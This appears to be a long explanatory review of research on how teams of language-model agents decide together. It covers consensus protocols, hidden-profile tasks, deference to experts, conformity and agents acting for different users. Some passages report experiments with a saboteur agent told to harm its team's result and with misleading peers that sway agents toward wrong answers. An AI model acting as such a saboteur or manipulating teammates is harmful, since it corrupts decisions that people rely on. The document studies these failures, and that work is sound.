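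Only part of this is likely to apply to language-model agents. Different instructions can give two agents different goals and definitions, but copies of one model share a vocabulary and training, which may make terms easier to explain once someone asks. Personal conflict accounted for some of the harm in the laboratory studies, and there is no good reason to assume that agents build up resentment as the physician and therapist did. Wudaru and Prencipe argue that strong identification with a professional group widens the gaps. Agents may be similar, since Del Giudice and colleagues found that they side with others that carry the same label, although the labels in that study did not come with different definitions of the task.

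A leader who can make the decision can end a dispute like this without resolving it. If the leader also takes "failure" to mean that a customer has to try again, it will decide quickly and may never learn what worried the security agent.

### Why computer systems elect leaders

Groups can fail to decide even when their members have no opinions or expertise. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved this for processes, which are programs that run separately and exchange messages. Each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and all those that decide must choose the same value. Every message eventually arrives, but it can take any length of time. The processes have no clocks and make no random choices. One may stop without warning, and the others cannot tell whether it has stopped or is just slow.

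Under these conditions, any procedure that can produce either value and never produces conflicting decisions has a possible run in which no process ever decides. A process that waits for a silent teammate may wait forever, but one that goes ahead risks contradicting a decision the teammate has already made.

The proof begins by supposing that the starting values always determine the outcome. Some sets of starting values must then lead to 0 and others to 1. Changing one process's value at a time can turn any set into any other, so somewhere a single change must flip the outcome. But the process whose value changed might stop before sending a message. The others would then have the same information in both cases and would have to reach the same decision. This contradiction means that at least one set of starting values leaves both outcomes open.

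Fischer and colleagues then show that an unlucky order of messages can keep both outcomes open indefinitely. Any step that settled the outcome would take place at one particular process. If that process stopped responding, the others could not detect whether it had taken the step, yet they would still have to reach a decision. The right message delays can always prevent such a step, even if every message is eventually delivered. The processes can then run forever without deciding, even though none of them crashes, because they have to allow for the possibility that one might.

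The theorem does not imply that computers will usually fail to agree. Fischer and colleagues point out that practical systems can use more realistic assumptions about timing, or require a decision only with probability 1 instead of in every conceivable run. Paxos (Leslie Lamport, 1998) and Raft (Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout, 2014) are widely used to keep copies of data consistent across servers, and both rely on a leader to make steady progress.

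Raft divides time into numbered terms. A server becomes leader by winning votes from a majority, and each server can vote only once per term, so a term cannot have two leaders. The leader puts incoming requests in order and sends them to the other servers. A request counts as decided once the leader has stored it on a majority of servers during its term. If a server hears nothing from the leader for a certain time, it starts a new election. Each server's waiting time is random, so servers rarely become candidates at the same moment.

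In Paxos, a protocol that helps servers agree, several servers may make numbered proposals, and a higher-numbered proposal can block a lower one before the group accepts it. Without a single leader, two servers can therefore keep blocking each other's proposals so that neither succeeds. Choosing one server to make all the proposals solves this problem.

The theorem applies to both procedures. If the servers mistake a slow leader for a failed one, they hold an unnecessary election, which causes a delay but cannot produce conflicting decisions. A long enough series of badly timed elections could prevent any decision, but this is very unlikely in an ordinary network.

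Some of the theorem's assumptions fit language-model agents well. An agent may spend seconds or hours on a tool call, and it may stop silently because its program crashes or its budget runs out. A teammate waiting for a reply often can't tell whether the agent is still working or has stopped. Developers of teams whose agents work at their own pace therefore need a rule for when to continue without a member that hasn't replied.

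Other assumptions of the theorem fit AI agents poorly. Developers can give agents clocks and deadlines, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Randomness alone does not guarantee a decision, but it puts the agents outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem also has little bearing on experiments that run in rounds. In the number game, every message arrived before the next round began, so message delays cannot explain why teams were still undecided after 50 rounds.

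Paxos and Raft also depend on servers that follow the procedure exactly. A language model may misread an instruction, vote twice or announce a result that the votes do not support. The safer design has ordinary software count votes and run leader elections, and leaves only the content of the decision to the agents.

Electing a leader would settle less for specialist agents than it does for servers, even if the election ran perfectly. Servers need only a common record, so each one stores the leader's entry without judging whether it is wise. The security agent, however, may have instructions to reject the design that the leader proposes. If the decision rule still requires that agent's consent, the team can elect a leader in the first round and still finish without a sign-in system.

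## Why do specialists fail to pool what each one knows?

Specialists can also fail when they have no conflict, as the sign-in agents did when they all voted for C without mentioning their private facts. Psychologists have studied this problem in people since 1985 using hidden-profile tasks, and researchers now give similar tasks to language-model agents. The usual outcome is false consensus. Stalls are rare in the human studies, and most agent experiments end with a vote, which rules them out.

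### How a hidden profile works

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates the problem with eleven equally convincing facts, seven favouring option A and four favouring option B. Three members hold these facts as follows.

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Preference |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
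| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | A |

Each member sees three facts for A and four for B, so all three arrive preferring B. Discussion could correct the mistake, but a fact comes up only if someone who knows it mentions it. Suppose each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know then has a 66 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), while a fact that only one of them knows has a 30 per cent chance. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to mention facts that favour the option they already prefer, which here is B.

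### The evidence from people

Stasser and Titus tested this account on 57 groups of four students, who read about three candidates for student president and then chose one together. When every student had all the facts, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When each student had only some of the facts, 18 per cent did, even though the researchers had warned them that teammates might have other facts. In these groups, the share of students who preferred the best candidate fell from 23 per cent before the discussion to 19 per cent after it. Only one of the 57 groups failed to reach a decision.

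In some groups, the researchers arranged the facts so that two members would lean towards one of the weaker candidates and two towards the other. They expected this disagreement to bring out more facts, but these groups did no better. The seven groups that found the best candidate from partial information all happened to include at least two members who had favoured that candidate from the start.

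In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that groups whose members held different information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information. According to Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, the meta-analysis also found that decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of their unique information the members pooled, but only 0.25 with how far the discussion concentrated on unique information. Squaring these correlations shows that pooling accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in decision quality, and concentration on unique information for about 6 per cent.

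Whether a fact is mentioned at all therefore seems to matter more than how much of the conversation it takes up. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, likewise blame too little pooling rather than a bias towards shared facts.

Groups fail to pool what their members know even when those members have no conflicting interests. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which the researchers gave all members the same preferences and a financial incentive, and most groups still chose the worse option. Professional training does not prevent the failure either, since *Zoom and its Discontents* reports that clinical teams made more wrong diagnoses in hidden-profile cases than in control cases. The same article notes that Lu, Yuan and McLeod found no difference between groups that met in person and groups that communicated by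 computer, so the problem does not depend on speaking aloud.

Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all human groups would fail even if their members exchanged every fact, because people judge new evidence in the light of their first preference. Stating preferences early makes this worse. In one experiment they review, 40 per cent of groups that exchanged facts first found the right answer, compared with 7 per cent of groups that began with preferences.

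### How agents miss the answer

For *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), Li, Naito and Shirado built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. They wrote three, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80 per cent of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20 per cent of the time when each had only its own.

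Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, 30.1 per cent of agents chose correctly after a group discussion in which the facts were divided among them. Single agents that had all the facts from the start chose correctly 80.7 per cent of the time.

In one task, four village leaders must evacuate everyone to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that West City and East Town have places to stay and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one fact the others don't. The first knows the river is just below the bridge to West City, and the second knows a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill.

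The first problem is which facts the agents mention. An agent that hasn't heard about the dam has little reason to bring up a river below a bridge, because the river sounds reassuring. The agents also don't know that their facts differ, and their instructions limit each message to one or two sentences. An agent that picked two of its eight facts at random would leave out its one private fact three times in four.

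The agents then repeat what they all know. If one agent praises East Town's volunteers and two others agree, the volunteers start to seem like three separate reasons to go there, although all the agents read about them in the same brief. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people make this mistake too, because they fail to correct for repetition.

The discussion ends when someone proposes the favourite and nobody asks for more information. Li and colleagues quote a typical message from the weaker models, "I agree—let's choose East Town". Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best at 67 per cent, were more likely to point out that a teammate's fact was new to them and to ask what else the others knew.

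To test whether the agents were failing to share facts or to combine them, Li and colleagues had each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The improvement would be smaller on the full benchmark, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55 per cent without any help, but the result shows that agents can combine the facts once they have them. Li and colleagues also tried adding a secretary agent to summarise each round, though it could include only facts that the agents had already mentioned. Accuracy rose less, especially for GPT-4.1, which reached only 24.1 per cent.

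Agents may be better than people at reasoning from a complete set of facts but worse at assembling one. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of human volunteers. When given all the facts, 60 per cent of the people chose correctly, compared with 73 per cent of GPT-4.1 agents. When the facts were divided among group members, 39 per cent of the people were right after discussion, compared with 23 per cent of the agents.

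### Prompts, dissent and group size

Li and colleagues used the same three tasks to test whether instructions could solve the problem for GPT-4.1.

| Condition | Agents choosing correctly |
| :- | :- |
| Divided facts, before discussion | 0.8% |
| Divided facts, after discussion | 23.3% |
| Prompt explains that agents have different facts | 36.7% |
| Prompt asks agents to share all their information | 46.7% |
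| All facts from the start, no discussion | 73.3% |

Even asking the agents directly to share everything closed only about half the gap, perhaps partly because they still had to keep their messages short. Longer discussions did not solve the problem either. Accuracy was 11 per cent after 5 rounds, 23 per cent after 15 and 13 per cent after 20, although the drop could be chance.

Groups came closest to deadlock when their agents were told to be confrontational. Li and colleagues report that these groups failed to converge, and that no run produced a majority for the right answer. Each run ended in a vote whether or not the agents agreed, but a team that needed a majority might have reached no decision. Under most of the other prompts, the share of agents that were right almost equalled the share of groups with a correct majority, so members of a group were usually right together or wrong together.

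Instructing one of the four agents to oppose the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 per cent on these tasks. A devil's advocate can therefore disrupt a team that already shares its facts well.

Larger groups generally did worse. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three, 25 points in groups of four and less than 1 point in groups of seven. There were only five tasks for groups of seven, and groups of six did better than groups of five. Still, a decline would be expected if the answer depends on every member's private fact, because each added member brings another fact that the team can miss. If each agent mentions its fact with probability 0.8, four agents bring out all the facts 41 per cent of the time, and seven agents only 21 per cent.

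### Stronger models and the problem of trust

On HiddenBench, a model's size and its accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well it worked in a group. For example, versions of GPT-5 did little better than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. These models are now old, but most of the newer ones that Anthropic tested also did badly. In Anthropic's test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, in 400 discussions for each model.

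Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85 per cent of the time. For the other Claude models, the figure was between 17 and 36 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

Anthropic concludes that more intelligent models do perform better on this task. Its evidence is mainly the jump in performance by Mythos 5, so this may be compatible with Li and colleagues' results. Ability might make little difference until a model is much stronger than the ones they tested.

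According to Anthropic, the agent with the decisive fact has to recognise its importance, and the others have to believe that agent over an apparent consensus. But believing a lone teammate can also be a mistake. In a separate experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could notice when one scout contradicted the others. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the less powerful Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

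Making agents generally more sceptical would help them catch the lying scout, but it would also make them more likely to dismiss a teammate who has the one fact that matters. Making them more open would have the opposite effects. Anthropic argues that trust should depend on the circumstances, as it does in a court that discounts testimony from interested parties but protects a lone witness. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so an agent can apparently be good at both. Developers who give a blanket instruction are more likely to face the trade-off. For example, a security agent told to distrust unverified claims might reject the report that should have changed the team's decision.

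### Controlling who speaks and what they are asked

A simple procedure can get agents to share many of the missing facts. Li and colleagues had each agent spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason the current favourite might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and any remaining uncertainty before voting. On the 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 80 per cent, although the agents were never told that they had different facts.

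Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, developed a system that adapts to the discussion as it unfolds. After every message, each agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The system uses these reports and the transcript to measure the group's uncertainty and disagreement, the length of the discussion, and how much the latest message added or repeated. It also calculates a score for premature consensus:

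P = p* · (1 − G)

Here p* is the average probability that the agents give the leading option, and G is a rating from 0 to 1 of the new evidence in the latest message. The score applies only in the early rounds, when p* is above 0.7 and G is below 0.3. If the agents give East Town an average probability of 0.8 after a message with an evidence rating of 0.1, P is 0.72.

A controller then chooses what to ask for next. It can ask the agent that disagrees most with the group to test the favourite or explain its own view, or it can ask the agent that has spoken least for a new fact or for evidence that supports or rules out an option. In the simplest version, the controller follows fixed rules, such as issuing a challenge when confidence is high but there is little new evidence. Other versions use a small neural network or a language model, which in one version can also end the discussion and call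 a vote. The controller never proposes an answer itself.

Before a request takes effect, the system tries every available request from the same point in the discussion. It gives each resulting state a score, J, which rises with problems such as disagreement and repetition and falls with new evidence. A request's "regret" is its J minus the lowest J. Babu and colleagues use earlier discussions to set a limit on regret for each round. With 19 such discussions and a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, the limit would be the 18th smallest regret. If the regret of the controller's choice exceeds the limit, the system replaces that choice with the request with the lowest regret.

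This method, called conformal calibration, guarantees that the controller's choice will fall within the limit at least 90 per cent of the time in a given round, provided that the new discussion is statistically similar to the earlier ones. It does not guarantee that the team's answer is right, because J measures how the discussion is going, and an orderly discussion can still produce a wrong answer.

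On HiddenBench, the version with fixed rules averaged 83 per cent accuracy across 12 models, compared with 26 per cent when the agents took turns. It also beat single agents with all the facts by 13 points. The guarantee contributed little, since the same rules averaged about 82 per cent on those models without the conformal check. Some of the improvement may come from the prompts, which identify the facts that only that agent can see. HiddenBench's standard prompts don't do this, and in Li and colleagues' test, explaining the difference between shared and unshared facts to GPT-4.1 agents raised their accuracy by 13 points.

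Babu and colleagues also removed the requests one at a time. On average, accuracy fell by 4.6 points without the request for evidence for or against an option, fell by 3.8 points without the request for a new fact, and did not change without the request to explain a disagreement. Drawing out quiet agents therefore seems to matter more than getting agents to argue.

Ending the discussion early can make success less likely. In a test with Qwen3-8B that chose at random among the acceptable requests, the language-model controller succeeded 83 per cent of the time and took 9.5 rounds on average. The version that could call a vote stopped after 5.4 rounds on average and succeeded only 63 per cent of the time. But in the main test, both versions succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

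Teams that mixed four different models also did well, but their results depended on which model held which facts. With fixed rules, accuracy ranged from 88 to 97 per cent as the same four models were moved between positions. A company may therefore get a worse decision from the same team if it gives the most important documents to the weakest agent.

The improvement was smaller when agents had to combine private preferences instead of facts. Babu and colleagues created travel-planning tasks in which each agent represented a traveller with likes and dislikes of different strengths, and the right plan was the one with the highest total score. The best version of Consilience averaged 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for taking turns. Agents that knew everyone's preferences but did not discuss them scored only 37 per cent, so weighing one traveller's wishes against another's was hard on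 these tasks even with complete information.

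## Do teams defer to a member they know to be the expert?

When the decisive facts are scattered across a team, nobody has the right answer at the start, so there is nobody to defer to. The decision should be easier if one member already knows best and the others know who it is. Pappu and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Their teams of four equal agents always ended with a majority vote, so the results concern bad decisions rather than failures to decide.

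### Ranking tasks with a known expert

In two of Pappu and colleagues' tasks, teams ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. NASA and the US Coast Guard supplied the correct rankings. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it the official reasoning about each item. In the third task, the student election, which was a hidden profile, the expert held all the private facts about the candidates.

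A ranking's error is the sum of how many places each item is from its correct position. If a team swaps the items that belong first and third, each is two places off, so the error is 4.

In some runs, the agents didn't know that one of them was an expert. In others, Pappu and colleagues told the whole team which agent had produced the most accurate ranking. They instructed the agents to use that ranking as a baseline, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid "compromising or averaging".

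| Average error (lower is better) | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Moon landing | 14.8 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Yacht fire | 20.0 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student election | 2.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Even teams that knew who the expert was had errors roughly 50 to 80 per cent larger than the expert's own. In the election, ranking the four candidates at random would give an average error of 5. Teams did worse than this before they knew who the expert was, and only slightly better afterwards.

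Pappu and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts. Failure to identify the expert is the part that naming the expert should remove, and failure to use the expert is the rest. Naming the expert didn't help at all on the Moon task. It removed about 1 of the 12 points of excess error on the yacht task and a little under half of the excess error on the election task.

Discussion makes a team's ranking worse when some members know much less than others. When all four agents had the expert's information, their teams did about as well as one expert alone on the Moon task and slightly better on the other two, though with only nine runs per task.

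A team of specialists is more likely to have several partial experts. Pappu and colleagues therefore also split the information among the four agents and compared the team with a single agent that had all of it. On the election task, telling the team who knew about which candidate reduced the error from 5.0 to 3.8, compared with 2.6 for the single agent. On the Moon task, telling the team who knew what reduced the error only from 30.1 to 29.4, compared with 15.9 for the single agent.

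The agents in these tasks ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are small and now old models. In earlier studies, human teams performed as well as their expert once they knew who it was. Pappu and colleagues contrast the agents with those teams, but did not run human groups under the same instructions, so the comparison is rough.

### Questions with one right answer

Pappu and colleagues then tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five public test sets, where the expert changes from question to question.

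| Correct answers | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Ceiling |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The ceiling is the score a team would get if it gave the right answer whenever at least one of its agents had it. Pappu and colleagues define the relative synergy gap as the team's shortfall from this ceiling, divided by the ceiling. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard specialist questions, the gap is (47.5 − 28.0) / 47.5, or 41.1 per cent, the largest on the five sets. This figure comes from teams that didn't know who the expert was, though the paper's conclusion attributes it to teams that did. When teams were told who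 the expert was, the gap was 24.2 per cent.

The teams did better against an easier standard, their best single model. Teams without a named expert came within two points of their best model on four of the five sets and fell well behind only on MATH-500. Teams with a named expert beat their best model on four sets and fell half a point short on the fifth.

That advantage depended on knowing the correct answers. Whenever at least one agent had answered a question correctly, Pappu and colleagues named such an agent to the team, which a real team could not do for itself. The ceiling also counts lucky guesses. If four agents guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68 per cent of the time, but its teammates would have no reason to follow it.

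Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams' main difficulty is using the expert, not identifying it. This conclusion fits the results on the survival tasks better than those on the test questions. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap to the ceiling. On SimpleQA it closed 9 of 11 points, though the prompt for that set described the expert's answer as "known to be correct".

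The difference is probably because rankings have middle positions and most test questions don't. Members who disagree about where to rank a heater can place it halfway down the list, but there is no answer halfway between two names. The sign-in agents could compromise on B only because the company had a design that lay between A and C. Most of the teams that answered the test questions also included stronger models, but this is unlikely to explain all of the difference. The MATH-500 team ran on the two small models from the ranking tasks and two weaker ones, and naming the expert still raised its score from 63 to 75 per cent.

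On Humanity's Last Exam, the team's members scored 29, 15, 14 and 12.5 per cent alone. A majority vote without discussion scored 14 per cent, while the team scored 28 per cent after discussion. Discussion would probably not have doubled the score if the agents had given every teammate equal weight, so the strongest model's answer probably prevailed in many of the disagreements.

In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of this on multiple-choice questions. Five copies of one language model, with different role or style prompts, talked for five rounds. Bause and colleagues fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model of stubborn opinions to the discussions to calculate how much each agent's initial belief affected the outcome. A few agents usually had most of the influence, but they were not the same agents on every question. Agents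 that put more probability on the right answer tended to have more influence, but confidence predicted influence best, especially when measured relative to the other agents.

Bause and colleagues also worked out when such a team beats its best member:

specialisation gain + diversity > routing regret

The specialisation gain is how much error the team would avoid if the best agent for each question answered it, rather than the best agent overall. Diversity is the error that cancels out when the team combines agents with different beliefs. Routing regret is the extra error from giving influence to agents that are not the best on a given question.

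Suppose the best agent has an average error of 0.30, and choosing the right agent every time would reduce it to 0.18, a specialisation gain of 0.12. If the average error, weighted by each agent's actual influence in the discussion, is 0.34, the regret is the difference between 0.34 and 0.18, or 0.16. A diversity benefit of 0.06 then lowers the team's error to 0.28, slightly better than the best agent's. Without that benefit, the team would do worse than the best agent alone.

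The regret stays small only if confident agents are usually right. When they aren't, a team that follows them can agree on a wrong answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three debating agents with three that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Debate raised the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. It was only about one percentage point more accurate than a majority vote on the agents' first answers.

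*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In four domains, groups of three agents reached a consensus with less error than the average of their opening answers, so discussion improved on simple averaging. This is compatible with Pappu and colleagues' results, because a team can match or beat its average member, as theirs did, and still underuse its expert.

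### How the agents lose the expert's answer

In the Moon exchange about the portable heater, two teammates sought a compromise despite instructions not to. One wrote "I believe we can find a balance", and the other answered the expert's objection with "I propose a compromise".

To find out whether such moves mattered, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro label the messages in about 30 discussions per task, all with a named expert. Two people checked 50 of the discussions and agreed with 94 per cent of the labels. Pappu and colleagues then correlated the number of times each behaviour occurred with how far the team's error exceeded the expert's. A positive correlation means that teams did worse when the behaviour was more common.

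| Behaviour | Moon landing | Yacht fire | Student election |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Non-expert defers to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-expert proposes a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert keeps its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

On the Moon and election tasks, teams that compromised more tended to make worse decisions, while those that deferred more to their expert tended to make better ones. None of the correlations for the yacht task was statistically significant, nor was the one for expert persistence on the Moon task. The figures also pool teams running on different models, so a model that compromises often and ranks badly for some other reason could produce part of the pattern.

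An experiment with the prompt gives better evidence that deference itself helps. Pappu and colleagues used a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that work best. On the Moon task, it produced a prompt that described the safest strategy as copying the expert's ranking exactly. With this prompt, the team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, while the expert's error was 13.6. Deference therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the team and the expert, but a team that only copies one member has little reason to discuss the task.

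A more persuasive description of the expert might also help. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record changed agents' preferences more than professional status did in all three models they tested. They also cite work by Kasprova and colleagues (2026) in which explicit reliability rankings changed which agents had influence. A company could tell its agents how often the security agent has been right, instead of just calling it a security expert. But the teams in the survival tasks were already told in the prompt that the expert's ranking was the most accurate, and they still compromised.

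### Larger teams and saboteurs

Pappu and colleagues repeated the ranking tasks with teams of two, four and eight agents. Larger teams fell further behind their expert, even when they were told who the expert was. The correlations between team size and this gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.59.

Simple averaging would have the same effect. Suppose the expert correctly places an item 13th and every other agent places it 5th. The average is 9th in a team of two, 7th in a team of four and 6th in a team of eight. The team's error on the item grows from four places to seven because the expert's share of the average shrinks.

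Now suppose 5th is correct and the agent that says 13th is a saboteur. The averages are the same as before, but the error shrinks from four places to one. A team that gives every member equal weight dilutes an unusual position whether it comes from the best member or the worst.

The saboteur experiment fits this account. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to harm the team's result, while the others had only their general knowledge. The teams' rankings hardly worsened on either survival task, although each condition had only three runs. The majority vote would also have helped protect the teams, since a lone agent, whether expert or saboteur, can't win outright without persuading another agent.

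In the team-size experiment, every agent added to the team was a non-expert, so the results do not show that large teams are bad in themselves. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) sets out the trade-off more generally. Adding a below-average agent lowers the team's average quality but may raise the quality of its best available answer. The change in the expected result is

s × (change in best answer) + (1 − s) × (change in average)

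where s, between 0 and 1, measures how well the team selects among its members' answers. If a new agent raises the best answer by 4 points and lowers the average by 4, it helps only when s is above 0.5. A team that merely averages has an s of 0 and should consist of its best agent alone.

Teams are worse at resisting a saboteur that seems competent or has allies. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) tested an agent that had to give a judgment after hearing from misleading peers. An agent running on Qwen2.5 7B made worse judgments when the peers ran on larger or more capable models. A prompt that tells everyone to copy the expert would be even riskier, because a saboteur with the expert's label could decide the result.

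In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B was much less likely to abandon a correct answer when one other model supported it. They gave it questions it could answer correctly, along with prepared arguments from four other models. When all four argued for the same wrong answer, it switched to that answer 80 per cent of the time. When one of the four argued for the right answer, it switched only 13 per cent of the time. The one correct argument helped less when all four arguments appeared as the model's own earlier messages, and the model then changed its answer 60 per cent of the time.

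### Does training make agents too agreeable?

Pappu and colleagues hypothesize that agents compromise partly because of how developers train them. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it to follow instructions. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer. If people prefer agreeable answers, the model may learn to look for a middle position even when one side knows better. Pappu and colleagues did not test this by comparing trained models with their base versions.

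Kumarappan and Mujoo did make that comparison, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families. They chose questions that both the base and trained versions of a model answered correctly on their own, then added arguments from three other models for one wrong answer. They presented the arguments in three ways, which gave 12 comparisons. In all but two, both from the Mistral family, the base model gave in at least as often as the trained one. For example, when the arguments were presented as the model's own earlier messages, the Qwen base model gave in 92 per cent of the time and the trained version 38 per cent.

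This is good evidence that small models can be easily swayed before anyone trains them to be agreeable, but it does not show why agents compromise with experts. The models read fixed messages and chose one of four answers, so they had no expert to follow and no middle position to propose. Training could make a model better at resisting a wrong majority and also more inclined to compromise in a negotiation.

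Other comparisons do not clearly support the hypothesis either. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) compared models trained on example answers with versions trained on people's preferences between answers. If preference training made models agreeable, the second group should have been easier to persuade, but the differences were not significant. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), an exploratory study based on the jury film *12 Angry Men*, links heavier RLHF to rigidity instead of agreeableness, but it covers few models, and they also differ in ways other than training. Rigidity could also keep a team from using its expert, because a rigid non-expert would not defer to it.

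*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) attributes conformity to training methods, because a model's ability did not predict how often it conformed. GPT-4o mini conformed 64 per cent of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 79 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B 92 per cent. But these models differ in their data and design as well as their later training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

A direct test would be to give the Moon task to teams that differ only in their training and count the compromises. Base models are poorly suited to this test because they continue text and don't reliably follow instructions. Versions of one model from successive stages of training would be easier to compare, since they could all hold the discussion.

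## What happens when each agent acts for a different person?

The agents in the Moon and yacht tasks disagreed about the answer, but they shared the goal of an accurate ranking. Agents that act for different people may have no common goal, and one person's gain can be another's loss. Paliskara and colleagues measured how much this worsens outcomes in four settings, using 77 scenarios and five recent models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Qwen3.8-max.

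In each scenario, several simulated users must share something they all need. In one arrangement, a single-agent coordinator acts for all of them. In another, each user has a separate agent in a peer team. The third, the silent team, is a peer team whose agents cannot send messages. Comparing the two teams shows the effect of messaging.

| Score | Opus 5, peer team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, peer team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
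| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Shared budget: value of finished jobs, compared with the best plan | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue: value of merged changes, compared with the best plan | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patients seen in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |
| Group bookings: one user's special request honoured | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |

Software calculated these scores from the logs. The users are simulated, and their replies come from scripts or another language model, so they can't lose patience or call one another as real people might. All the agents in a team run on the same model. They differ in whom they act for and what that person has told them, but not in expertise. The results therefore apply to a company's security and cost agents only to the extent that those agents have conflicting orders or separate information.

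Paliskara and colleagues are releasing all but the three merge queue scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running its 74 scenarios once with Opus 5 peer teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), so few other researchers can afford to repeat the work.

### A budget that runs out overnight

In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers have 92 jobs waiting to run overnight. The jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs supply evidence for Monday's decision about a product launch. Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper, although the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 jobs are routine checks, and Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. All of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's would use 99 million tokens, so an agent that has read all four researchers' messages can easily find a sensible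 plan.

The jobs start automatically within 25 minutes. If nobody intervenes, together they use 320,000 tokens a minute, and the budget runs out after a little over five hours. By then, Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's jobs are each about a third complete. An unfinished job earns nothing, so inaction is close to the worst choice. Teams without messages reached 7 per cent of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. Messages raised this to 30 and 12 per cent, still less than half of what the coordinators achieved.

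In larger teams, most agents never did anything to the jobs. For Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16, which is only one or two agents per team. For GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Nadia's agent would be right to leave its jobs alone, but some agent has to withdraw Omar's and Rosa's jobs.

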